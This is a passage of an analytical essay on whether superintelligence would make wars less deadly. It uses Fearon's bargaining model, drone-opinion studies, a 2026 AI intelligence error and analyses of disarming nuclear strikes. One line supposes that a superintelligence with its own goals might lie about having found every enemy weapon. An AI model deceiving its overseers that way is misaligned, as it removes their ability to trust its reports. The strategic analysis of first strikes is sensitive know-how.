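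But it is an argument for competent checking, which requires far less than superintelligence. A human analyst spotted the problem in 2019, and linking two databases could have alerted the planners to it. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to recheck intelligence and flag errors that people had missed.

A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Commanders in a rush ignored the alerts they had, and they could ignore a superintelligence too. Political leaders likewise rejected the idea that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, though American military leaders had anticipated it, Just Security writes. Giving the machine the power to refuse a strike would solve this problem, but it would also give the machine a veto over the armed forces. That would be safe only if its owners were confident that it shared their goals.

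Commanders might use the time a superintelligence saved to launch more strikes instead of taking more care. Suppose that people and today's AI attack 500 targets a day and get 1% of them wrong, or five a day. A superintelligence that got only 0.1% wrong but attacked 1,000 targets an hour around the clock would make 24 mistakes a day, nearly five times as many. No country has enough worthwhile targets to keep that up for long, and the war might end sooner. But a lower error rate saves lives overall only if commanders don't use it as a reason to attack much more.

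Orders can be at fault even when the machine follows them well. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control used AI to look for fuel canisters near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One miscalculated its path and killed three civilians running for shelter. Moffett calls it the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians. Better AI might have flown the drone correctly, but his legal objection is to treating every fuel canister as a target. A more intelligent machine with the same orders would have destroyed more canisters.

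### Two criticisms of the historical argument

Some people present superintelligence as the next step in a trend towards shorter, cleaner wars. Critics can argue that there was no such trend, or accept that there was but deny that it would continue with superintelligence.

The first criticism is persuasive against the broad claim. Machine guns did not shrink armies, bombing cities did not bring the quick victories Douhet expected, and wars with guided weapons have sometimes lasted for years. The criticism is weaker against a narrower claim about guided weapons. In 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in a single night, killing around 100,000 people. With guided weapons, an air force that wants to destroy one factory no longer has to burn the district around it. Technology has made it much easier to spare civilians, but in Gaza and Minab the people using it accepted more risk to civilians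 than they had to.

The second criticism is that even if every guided bomb had saved lives, that record would have no bearing on how likely superintelligence is to bring new dangers. A laser-guided bomb can't form its own plans or design a new pathogen, and no state considered a nuclear attack to stop a rival from getting one. Superintelligence might bring all three dangers.

Critics who argue that superintelligence is too different from earlier weapons for past successes to count in its favour can't put much weight on the failures of Gatling and Douhet either. Those failures are relevant only where their causes would still be present. Several of the causes had more to do with people than with weapons. Rivals copied the machine gun, commanders used faster targeting to attack more often, enemies adapted, and leaders decided how many civilian deaths to accept. All of that could happen again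 as long as people give the orders. If a superintelligence gave them, the outcome would depend much more on its own goals, which no earlier weapon had.

Supporters face the same problem in reverse. They can leave history out and argue that a superintelligence would, by definition, see and foresee more than any general. But if they cite the progress from unguided to guided bombs, they also have to explain why Gaza and Iran, the most recent cases and the ones that used the most AI, should not count.

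## Whether cheaper wars would mean more wars

A weapon that made each war less deadly could still increase total deaths if it made war more common. The expected deaths from a dispute are the chance that it leads to war multiplied by the number of people the war would kill. If superintelligence cut the deaths in each war by 40% but doubled the chance of war, expected deaths would rise by 20%.

Most humanitarian arguments for superintelligence are about how many people each war would kill. Critics answer that governments avoid war partly because they lose soldiers, money and votes, and that they will fight more often once they stand to lose less. Supporters reply that nobody dares to attack a state that can fight without losing much. Both sides could be right, because a state may use the same strength to make demands or to resist them.

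### Fearon's bargaining model

Discussions of this question usually start with the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon finds war puzzling because it is wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it without fighting.

He gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that leaves them more than that. If war cost one state only $4, it would hold out for at least $46. That would narrow the range of deals both sides prefer to war, but a split giving that state $60 and the other $40 would still be within it.

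Fearon thinks rational states miss such deals for two main reasons. They may be unable to trust each other's promises, which drives preventive war during a race. They also keep their strength and willingness to fight secret, and have good reasons to lie about both.

In his model of secrecy, State A makes a single demand for a share of something worth 1 in total, and its rival either accepts or fights. State A would win a war with probability *w*, and fighting would cost it *a*. It doesn't know the rival's cost, only that any value from 0 to *B* is equally likely.

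On average, a war would win State A a share of *w*, so suppose it demands a little more, *w* + *d*. The rival fights if war would cost it less than *d*, and the chance of that is *d*/*B*. State A's average result is therefore:

(*d*/*B*)(*w* − *a*) + (1 − *d*/*B*)(*w* + *d*) = *w* + *d* − *d*(*a* + *d*)/*B*

When *a* is less than *B*, State A's expected payoff is highest if it demands *d* = (*B* − *a*)/2, which makes the chance of war (1 − *a*/*B*)/2. The lower State A's own cost *a*, the more it demands and the more often the rival fights.

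The table applies the formula to a war that would kill 10,000 of State A's people and 90,000 of the rival's. In the second row, new machines reduce losses for State A alone. In the third, both sides have the machines.

| Invented figures | *a* | *B* | Chance of war | State A's expected deaths (thousands) | Total expected deaths (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25% | 2.5 | 25 |
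| Cheaper for State A only (2,000 and 90,000 deaths per war) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 45% | 0.9 | 41.4 |
| Cheaper for both (2,000 and 18,000 deaths per war) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 25% | 0.5 | 5 |

When only State A has the machines, its expected deaths fall by 64%, but total expected deaths rise by 66%. To keep the total from rising, the machines would also have to reduce the rival's deaths, so that each war killed fewer than about 56,000 people instead of 92,000.

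If the losses from war fall in the same proportion on both sides, the chance of war doesn't change. The rival would give up less to avoid a war, and State A, knowing this, would demand less. Reducing these losses would then save many lives. But each state racing to build superintelligence is trying to reduce only its own losses.

### When cheap war deters

The same formula also supports the case for deterrence. Suppose the rival, whose war cost is 0.10, makes the demand and has to guess State A's cost. If that cost could be anything from 0 to 0.20, the chance of war is again 25%. If machines cut State A's costs to a fifth, the highest possible cost is 0.04. The rival then gains nothing by demanding more than it would win on average in a war, so the chance of war falls to zero. In this model, then, machines that lower a state's war costs encourage it to challenge a status quo it dislikes,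 but also protect it when it wants to keep things as they are.

An overwhelming advantage could also prevent war. If war would cost State A 0.02, it does best to demand everything once its chance of winning passes 91%, and the formula no longer applies. At 99%, the rival fights only if war would cost it less than 0.01, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise it surrenders everything without a fight, much as Aschenbrenner hopes China would accept his deal. But this works only if the rival knows how far behind it is, and a state with a smaller lead would still face the 45% risk of war.

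### What the model leaves out

Real negotiations rarely consist of one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that states often reach agreement after several offers and counteroffers, as in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which began in 2003 and led to a deal in February 2007. Each reply can reveal something about how much a state fears war, so bargaining over months may be safer than the model suggests.

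The exact percentages depend on the assumption that every cost between 0 and *B* is equally likely. But Fearon's general solution allows many other cost distributions, and State A still demands more when war would cost it less.

Fearon measures the costs of war in his model relative to the value of whatever the states are fighting over, rather than in deaths, so a war over worthless land is costly even if it kills few people. A superintelligence that saved soldiers' lives but cost trillions of dollars might not make war less costly in this sense. A dictator who cares little about his soldiers' lives would hardly change his demands if fewer of them would die.

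Fearon also treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. He sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, though he thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice. In a democracy, voters are supposed to restrain such leaders, so much of the research on cheaper war asks whether voters object less when machines do the fighting.

### Drones and public support for force

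Drones let a government attack without risking a pilot. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested whether this makes Americans more willing to use force. They recruited more than 3,000 people online and gave each person one of 12 versions of a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen, with about 300 readers per version. The versions differed in who would attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and why (to fight terrorists, stop a threat to oil shipments, prevent mass killing or save a government from being overthrown).

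Readers supported drone strikes more than ground attacks whatever the purpose. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the goal was to stop mass killing. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones raised support by about as much as the usual gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip opinion when the country is almost evenly divided but would not make an unpopular war popular.

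Walsh and Schulzke ran a similar test for their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), using a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and another 1,202 people recruited online. This time every story was about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Many readers supported the attack however the military planned to carry it out, and support again differed only modestly between weapons.

Even this modest effect may be overstated. Leaders tend to choose drones where soldiers would be in most danger, so readers who learn that the government has chosen drones may imagine a different conflict from those who read about ground troops. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told readers that the weather had determined the choice. In three experiments, they found no difference in support between drones and ground troops.

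These experiments are fairly strong evidence that removing the risk to soldiers does little to win public support for a small attack. They are weaker evidence about a large war, in which machines might save thousands of soldiers instead of a handful. The best evidence about large wars comes from past ones. In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. If the pattern still held, a war with 100 casualties would have about 30 points more support than the same war with 10,000.

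But casualties add up as a war goes on, so Mueller's pattern could partly reflect impatience with a long war. Other studies that Walsh and Schulzke review suggest that Americans will accept losses if they think the war will secure important interests. A superintelligence expected to bring both few casualties and certain victory might therefore raise support more than drones have. Nobody has tested that combination at the scale of a major war.

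Drones may affect leaders, who decide when to go to war, more than they affect the public. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag describe drones as a "moral hazard", an insurance term for people taking less care to avoid a loss that somebody else will pay for. A president who can order a strike without risking a pilot has less reason to explain it to Congress or look for an alternative. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun predict that drones will make small wars easier to start but major wars less likely, because drones help states avoid escalation.

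The American record fits the part about small wars. Walsh and Schulzke count hundreds of drone strikes since 2002, mostly in Pakistan but also in Yemen, Somalia, Iraq and Syria. Critics blame the strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for as many as 800 civilian casualties, and some give much higher figures. The US military estimated that about 66,000 civilians died in Iraq from 2004 to 2009, including those killed by insurgents. Drones saved many lives if the strikes replaced invasions like the one in Iraq, but they added to the deaths if Washington would otherwise have left these places alone. Both probably happened, in different countries, but we can't tell from the casualty counts how often.

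### O'Hanlon on promises of easy victory

Leaders also start wars because they overestimate their chances of winning. Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often believe a new technology will bring them a quick, easy win. In 1914 Germany counted on its railways and arms factories to help it defeat France before it turned on Russia. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to beat the Viet Cong, and in 2003 the Bush administration hoped precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk". O'Hanlon thinks AI could be especially tempting to aggressors, because it speeds up fighting and might seem to let them eliminate the enemy's leaders at the start.

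A little overconfidence makes war much more likely in the bargaining model. Suppose war would cost State A 0.02, and it overestimates its chance of winning by five percentage points. It will demand 0.05 more than it should, and if its rival judges the odds correctly, the chance of war rises from 45% to 70%.

O'Hanlon's historical examples are mainly wars that happened and went badly. To show that new technology makes war more likely, he would also have to count the leaders who had it and stayed at peace. American leaders stayed at peace with the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, when they were well ahead in nuclear weapons. His examples are better evidence for his narrower warning that leaders who expect easy victories are often wrong.

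Superintelligence might even correct this mistake. Fearon notes that war is so complicated that analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions, and a superintelligence should make fewer such errors. It could have shown the Germans that their timetable for France was too optimistic. But leaders would still have to listen, and American leaders dismissed warnings about the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

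Supporters of deterrence can use O'Hanlon's argument to reach the opposite conclusion, because aggressors expect easy victories over countries that look weak. When North Korea invaded in 1950, the South had no tanks and American combat troops had left the year before. O'Hanlon suggests that Vladimir Putin expected Ukraine in 2022 to fall almost as easily as Crimea had in 2014. Neither invasion would have looked easy if the defenders had clearly had far better weapons. Marks defends advanced weapons on the same grounds.

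Fear of casualties can also make a strong country look weak. According to Walsh and Schulzke, Osama bin Laden cited the American withdrawal from Somalia as a sign that the United States would not accept the casualties of war. During a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told Americans that "you don't have the will". A country whose machines did the fighting would be harder to dismiss.

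Strength deters only if the other side can see it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country's chances were about even. Fearon explains that the Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but could not have convinced the Russians just by saying so, since a weak country would have made the same claim. Japan attacked and won. A superintelligence in a datacentre would be even easier to underestimate than an army, because foreign observers can at least count soldiers.

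Deterrence also protects only the side that has it. If the United States had superintelligence and China didn't, China would be less likely to start a war, but the United States might become more willing to start one. Supporters answer that democracies would use their advantage defensively. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good reason to doubt that they always would.

### Moyn on humane wars that don't end

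Cheaper wars might also last longer. In *Humane* (2021), the historian and law professor Samuel Moyn argues that efforts to make American wars less cruel have made it easier for them to continue. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lawyers and activists fought against torture and the killing of civilians. Moyn writes that as the worst abuses declined, and as drones and special forces replaced large armies, fewer people asked whether the United States should be fighting at all. He traces the worry to Leo Tolstoy, who feared that rules to make war gentler would help people accept it.

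Moyn's argument implies that a war's total deaths depend on how long it lasts as well as how many people it kills each year. A war that killed 10,000 people a year for three years would kill 30,000, while a more careful war that killed only 2,000 a year but lasted 20 years would kill 40,000.

The American war in Afghanistan lasted almost 20 years, which fits Moyn's account, but it's hard to say how much humane conduct prolonged it. The United States had no draft, and relatively few Americans were dying, so the public might have paid just as little attention to a crueller war. Cruelty doesn't reliably end wars, since both world wars went on for years while killing millions of people. There is therefore better evidence that low American losses helped the war continue than that concern for Afghan civilians did.

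This distinction matters less for superintelligence. If machines did the fighting, few of the state's own soldiers would die, and if the machines also followed the laws of war, there would be fewer scandals. Both pressures that might persuade a government to stop would weaken, and without them a war could go on for as long as the machines kept working.

The case for deterrence is that a strong enough state would not need to fight for 20 years, because its enemies would give in early or never start. This argument is more convincing for wars between governments, which have capitals, armies and bank accounts to lose, than for wars against insurgents like the Taliban, who waited for the strongest armed forces in the world to leave.

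### War by mistake

Some wars might start because people unknowingly act on an error. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 2026) describes one near miss. During the Iran war in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

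The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

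One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since the plan was to board the ship, not sink it. In 1993 American officials, without using AI, wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and China was furious but did not fight. But boarding a ship by force is more dangerous than inspecting it in port, and a shot fired by either crew could have led to retaliation.

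Cheap military operations make such mistakes more likely because commanders will act on weaker evidence. Suppose stopping a real shipment is worth 10 and boarding a ship costs 5, whatever it carries. A commander should then board only if the report is at least 50% likely to be true. If robots cut the cost to 1, a 10% chance is enough, and nine out of ten boardings ordered on evidence that weak would be mistakes. A careful commander would also count the risk of war with China, which robots would not reduce, but a careless one might count only the danger to the boarding party.

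Deterrence helps little here, because neither side intends to start a war. China might tolerate a boarding if it feared American superintelligence, but it might also see the boarding as the first move in a larger attack and strike while it still could.

A superintelligence would probably have identified the cargo correctly, and could have caught the chatbot's mistake before the report went out. But in 2026, people caught the mistake because they had time to go back to the original intelligence while the ship was still at sea. Lacey's proposal to let machines respond without permission would remove that chance to check.

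## Whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence

China and Russia could answer an American attack with nuclear weapons, which Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026 did not have. If a state with superintelligence left such a rival able to retaliate, it would not have complete dominance and could lose several cities in a war. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner therefore claims that superintelligence would probably also let its owner "preemptively take out" a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman make this one of two conditions for a decisive advantage, along with a very sudden leap in military power.

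Nuclear weapons protect even weak countries. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together produce a thousand times as much as North Korea. Yet the United States has little power to make Russia or North Korea concede on the issues they care about most.

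Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by the mid-2030s. He says an attacker would have to do several things at the same time: destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and underground silos, prevent the rival from launching on warning (firing when its sensors detect an attack, before anything lands), intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Silos are the easiest to find because they don't move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit.

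### Finding every submarine

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies hunt submarines mostly by listening. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can't fully solve the problem of detecting them. A search program may have to decide millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it is sensitive enough to catch quiet submarines, it raises more false alarms than its users can handle. Modern submarines are so quiet that two carrying nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

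Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. He assumes, in the hunters' favour, that each target stays in its own known area of 600,000 square kilometres, that the hunters detect everything within 10 kilometres, and that nobody interferes with them. Two hunters could sweep one area in 63 days, but the target may move into water they have already searched, so they need 180 days for a 95% chance of finding it. The chance of finding all five targets is about 10% after 60 days and about 77% (0.95⁵) after 180 days.

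If superintelligence made the search ten times as fast, the hunters would reach 77% in 18 days. They would also have to track each submarine until they found the last, because a disarming strike must hit them all at once. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

Underwater drones could trail the submarines. Stefanick calculates that if the drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, tracking submarines across 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make billions of drones, so the number alone doesn't refute him. But a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres could also alert the submarine, and a rival that noticed the network could jam it or confuse it with recordings of submarines. Russia and China also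 keep their missile submarines close to home, where mines, aircraft and sensors protect them.

Pimpale would add satellites. Some would use radar to look for the faint wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface, and others would use lasers, which he says can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is much more sceptical. He reviewed the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, would improve detection, and only modestly. He argues elsewhere that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future, and that quantum sensors don't address the problems that limit detection now.

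Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Neither assumes that superintelligence will fit a century of research into ten years, a rate at which 20 years of progress would take two. Their physical arguments are therefore more reassuring than their dates, because seawater would remain opaque however fast research went.

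Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the Navy could not have found them all at once.

### Finding every mobile launcher

China and Russia also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting and move in short bursts. AI is well suited to looking for them. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures to train the AI.

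To destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher, the attacker needs to know where it will be when the warhead arrives. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher just as the attacker fires, and the truck drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. During a 30-minute missile flight it could travel 20 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroyed any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 45 warheads for that one launcher. Pimpale mentions missiles that submarines could fire on a low path, covering 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. With that shorter flight time, the attacker would need only about five warheads.

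The area a missile truck could reach before a warhead arrives grows with the square of the truck's speed, so doubling its speed would raise the number of warheads needed to cover that area from five to about 20. Decoy trucks would multiply the number again. These figures are invented. An attacker that could track the truck continuously and steer its missile in flight might need only one warhead.

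Pimpale thinks a large group of radar satellites could find the launchers. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that such forecasts assume crews will operate their launchers poorly. He finds that simple changes in how crews operate can keep the missiles safe today, even from radar satellites, and that technical countermeasures can do so into the near future. During a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was less confident about China's launchers. He doubted that the space radar the United States was then planning could track them continuously, but warned that they might not survive anyway because the American arsenal was so large.

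### Blocking the order to fire

Instead of attacking a rival's weapons, an attacker could try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. It would have to disable the rival's warning systems, command posts and radio links at the same time. Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, said in the interview with Winter-Levy that the American command network has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy.

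Hacking is the most uncertain of the proposed routes, because outsiders know little about nuclear command and warning networks and AI is quickly getting better at finding software flaws. Delaney notes that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from other networks entirely. Pimpale himself thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright but might confuse or delay them, which could still help an attacker whose missiles were ten minutes from their targets.

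The attacker would have no safe, reliable way to rehearse. If it tested its malware on the rival's real network, the rival might detect the test and take it for the start of a war. A simulated copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network, which is a closely guarded secret.

Killing a country's leaders or cutting their communications with its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the country's leaders appeared to be dead.

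### Sending in small drones

Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country, find its nuclear weapons and sabotage them. The drones would have to reach every silo, launcher and bomber unseen and then act at the same moment. If guards found one early, they could search for the rest.

A machine the size of a mouse can't carry much fuel or explosive, so somebody would have to bring it close to its target, and its charge could jam a mechanism but not break open a silo. Guards could use nets, sealed doors and jammers against it, and it couldn't follow a submarine in the open ocean. Delaney considers drones that temporarily block launchers with small explosions, and expects them to miss enough launchers that the rival could still have dozens of working warheads.

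Infiltration has worked on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged nuclear-capable bombers parked in the open. But Russia kept most of its bombers, and an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to disable nearly all of its nuclear weapons.

### Intercepting what is launched

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete first strike. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. The three or so that got through carried conventional explosives and did limited damage, but with nuclear warheads they could have destroyed three cities.

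Suppose 200 warheads survive the first strike and the defence stops each one with probability *r*. If the interceptions are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is 1 − *r*²⁰⁰.

| Reliability of each interception | Chance that at least one of 200 arrives | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 10 |
| 99% | 87% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 99.95% | 10% | 0.1 |
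| 99.99% | 2% | 0.02 |

If the defence were 99% reliable against each warhead, the attacker would probably still lose at least one city. To cut that risk to 10%, the defence could fail only about once in 1,900 attempts. A better first strike would make interception much easier by leaving fewer warheads to stop. If only ten survived, 99% reliability would cut the risk to about 10%.

More interceptors would also help. Two independent shots that each succeed 98% of the time stop a warhead 99.96% of the time. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. If their failures were independent, even poor interceptors in those numbers would stop nearly every warhead.

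But interceptors depend on the same satellites, radars and software, so they could all fail together. If there were a 5% chance that a software fault or a successful attack disabled the whole system, there would be at least a 5% chance that all 200 warheads arrived, however many interceptors were built. That is ten warheads on average, compared with 0.1 in the table's 99.95% row.

Decoys cause a different problem because in space, where there is no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If a rival released nine convincing decoys with each warhead, the defence would face 2,000 objects instead of 200. It could shoot at everything, which would take ten times as many interceptors, or try to pick out the real warheads. If each real warhead had a 1% chance of being mistaken for a decoy, the chance that at least one arrived would rise back to about 88%, even with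 99.95% reliability against the rest. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* also lists manoeuvring warheads, several warheads on one missile, and attacks on the defences themselves as countermeasures.

Today's defences fall far short of the requirements in the table. They have less than 30 minutes to track and hit long-range missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects the comparison with Israel's defences and cites the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The physicists judged that within 15 years, the American system that intercepts missiles in mid-flight could be relied on only against the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

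In May 2025 Trump announced a much larger shield, the Golden Dome, which he said would cost $175 billion and be working before he left office, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. Winter-Levy gives a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop a nuclear bomb smuggled into a port, or Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

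### Whether AI would make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale answers that most of these objections are about cost. A missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor that stops it $10 million, so the side building missiles can always overwhelm the shield. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the side building the shield would have the advantage. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots, because so much of the money goes to engineering and paperwork.

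Pimpale's own figures support a smaller reduction in cost. At the two rocket companies he examines, production and launch operations account for 31% to 51% of spending. Even if AI made all research, engineering and administration free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that these costs could fall too, since a $100,000 device for orienting a satellite may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But a tenfold reduction would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching the $100,000 he needs would take a hundredfold reduction.

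Aschenbrenner's robot factories could supply the rest, if the leading state had time to build them. The rival could see radar satellites, space-based interceptors and underwater drones before they were ready, and could immediately start adding cheap decoys and faster trucks. Better software for analysing existing intelligence is more worrying, because the attacker could adopt it without the rival noticing. Winter-Levy warns that this could open dangerous "windows" in which a state can find more of its rival's weapons than the rival realises.

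Some defences also take years to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If AI found a flaw in the design, a new submarine that fixed it would take at least several years to build.

### Whether any leader would try it

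Weisiger thinks it "almost impossible to envision" that rational leaders would attempt a disarming strike. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single successful retaliation could do intolerable damage. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would reverse the first two conditions. Weisiger's conclusion therefore depends on the evidence about submarines, launchers and interceptors, which currently favours him.

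His point about intolerable damage would matter even if finding weapons became much easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a leader would have to gain from a first strike. If π is the chance that the strike fully succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking, the gain must be at least:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

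Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the attack has a 50% chance of success, the gain has to be worth at least 102, which is more than the damage from retaliation. At 90% the gain has to be worth only about 12, and at 99% about 2. A leader who was sure enough of success might therefore attack for a fairly small gain.

Nobody has a good way to become that sure. A state can't practise destroying another country's whole arsenal, and Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon. Decoys might have fooled the system. If it were a superintelligence with goals of its own, it might also be lying.

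The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which might not be true in a crisis. This is the main weakness in Weisiger's argument. Suppose the leader is 90% confident that a first strike would succeed, so that attacking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. If the leader thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the rival will strike first and do the full damage of 100, attacking looks better than waiting, even if there is nothing else to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting is never safe in a race for AGI, because the loser couldn't retaliate, but it reaches that conclusion by assuming that AGI brings total domination.

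Experts also disagree about how complete a strike has to be. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American policy has long been that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is far better than losing 20. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* likewise counts a strike as successful if the attacker avoids "unacceptable damage" in return. By that standard a superintelligence could succeed without finding every submarine, but the attacker might still lose millions of people, which would not be victory "without taking significant casualties".

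Cold War planners expected even a perfect strike on a country's nuclear forces to kill tens of millions of its people through fallout. Pimpale thinks very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce this to tens of thousands, which he considers "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". The lower death toll would make a strike more likely, and if the strike failed, the retaliation would be less restrained.

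The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union even from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without any, so even a new monopoly might not settle everyday disputes.

### How a threatened rival could respond

A rival could respond before superintelligence was ready, most simply by building more warheads. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) expects better tracking of launchers to cause arms races for this reason. If an attacker could destroy 95% of an arsenal and had a 99% chance of intercepting each surviving warhead, a rival that started with 400 warheads would have 20 left and an 18% chance of getting at least one through. With 2,000, it would have 100 left and a 63% chance. A larger arsenal could therefore save lives by preventing a strike, but if war came anyway, many more people could die.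 Pimpale doubts that a rival without advanced AI could afford to keep adding weapons while the leader's costs fell.

A rival could spend less by launching on warning, which means firing its silo-based missiles as soon as it detected an attack. It wouldn't lose the missiles, but it would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. If launching on warning raised the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points, and such a war would kill 100 million people, it would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, which could outweigh all the lives a superintelligence saved in smaller wars.

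A government that feared hackers or an attack on its leaders might let submarine captains or local commanders fire without further orders. Retaliation would then be much harder to prevent, but a madman or a mistaken officer could start a war, and any war would be harder to end. A quick victory depends on the losing government telling its forces to stop. If the attacker had killed that government's leaders or cut its communications, captains with standing orders to retaliate might never hear that their country wanted to surrender. *Against racing to AGI* warns that handing such decisions to AI could also make major wars more likely, including nuclear attacks on cities.

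A rival could instead attack the AI project before it was finished. Besides sabotage and strikes on datacentres, Delaney considers nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. The blasts would kill few people directly, but the loss of electricity would disrupt hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries. An early attack would save lives overall only if it prevented something worse and the United States didn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

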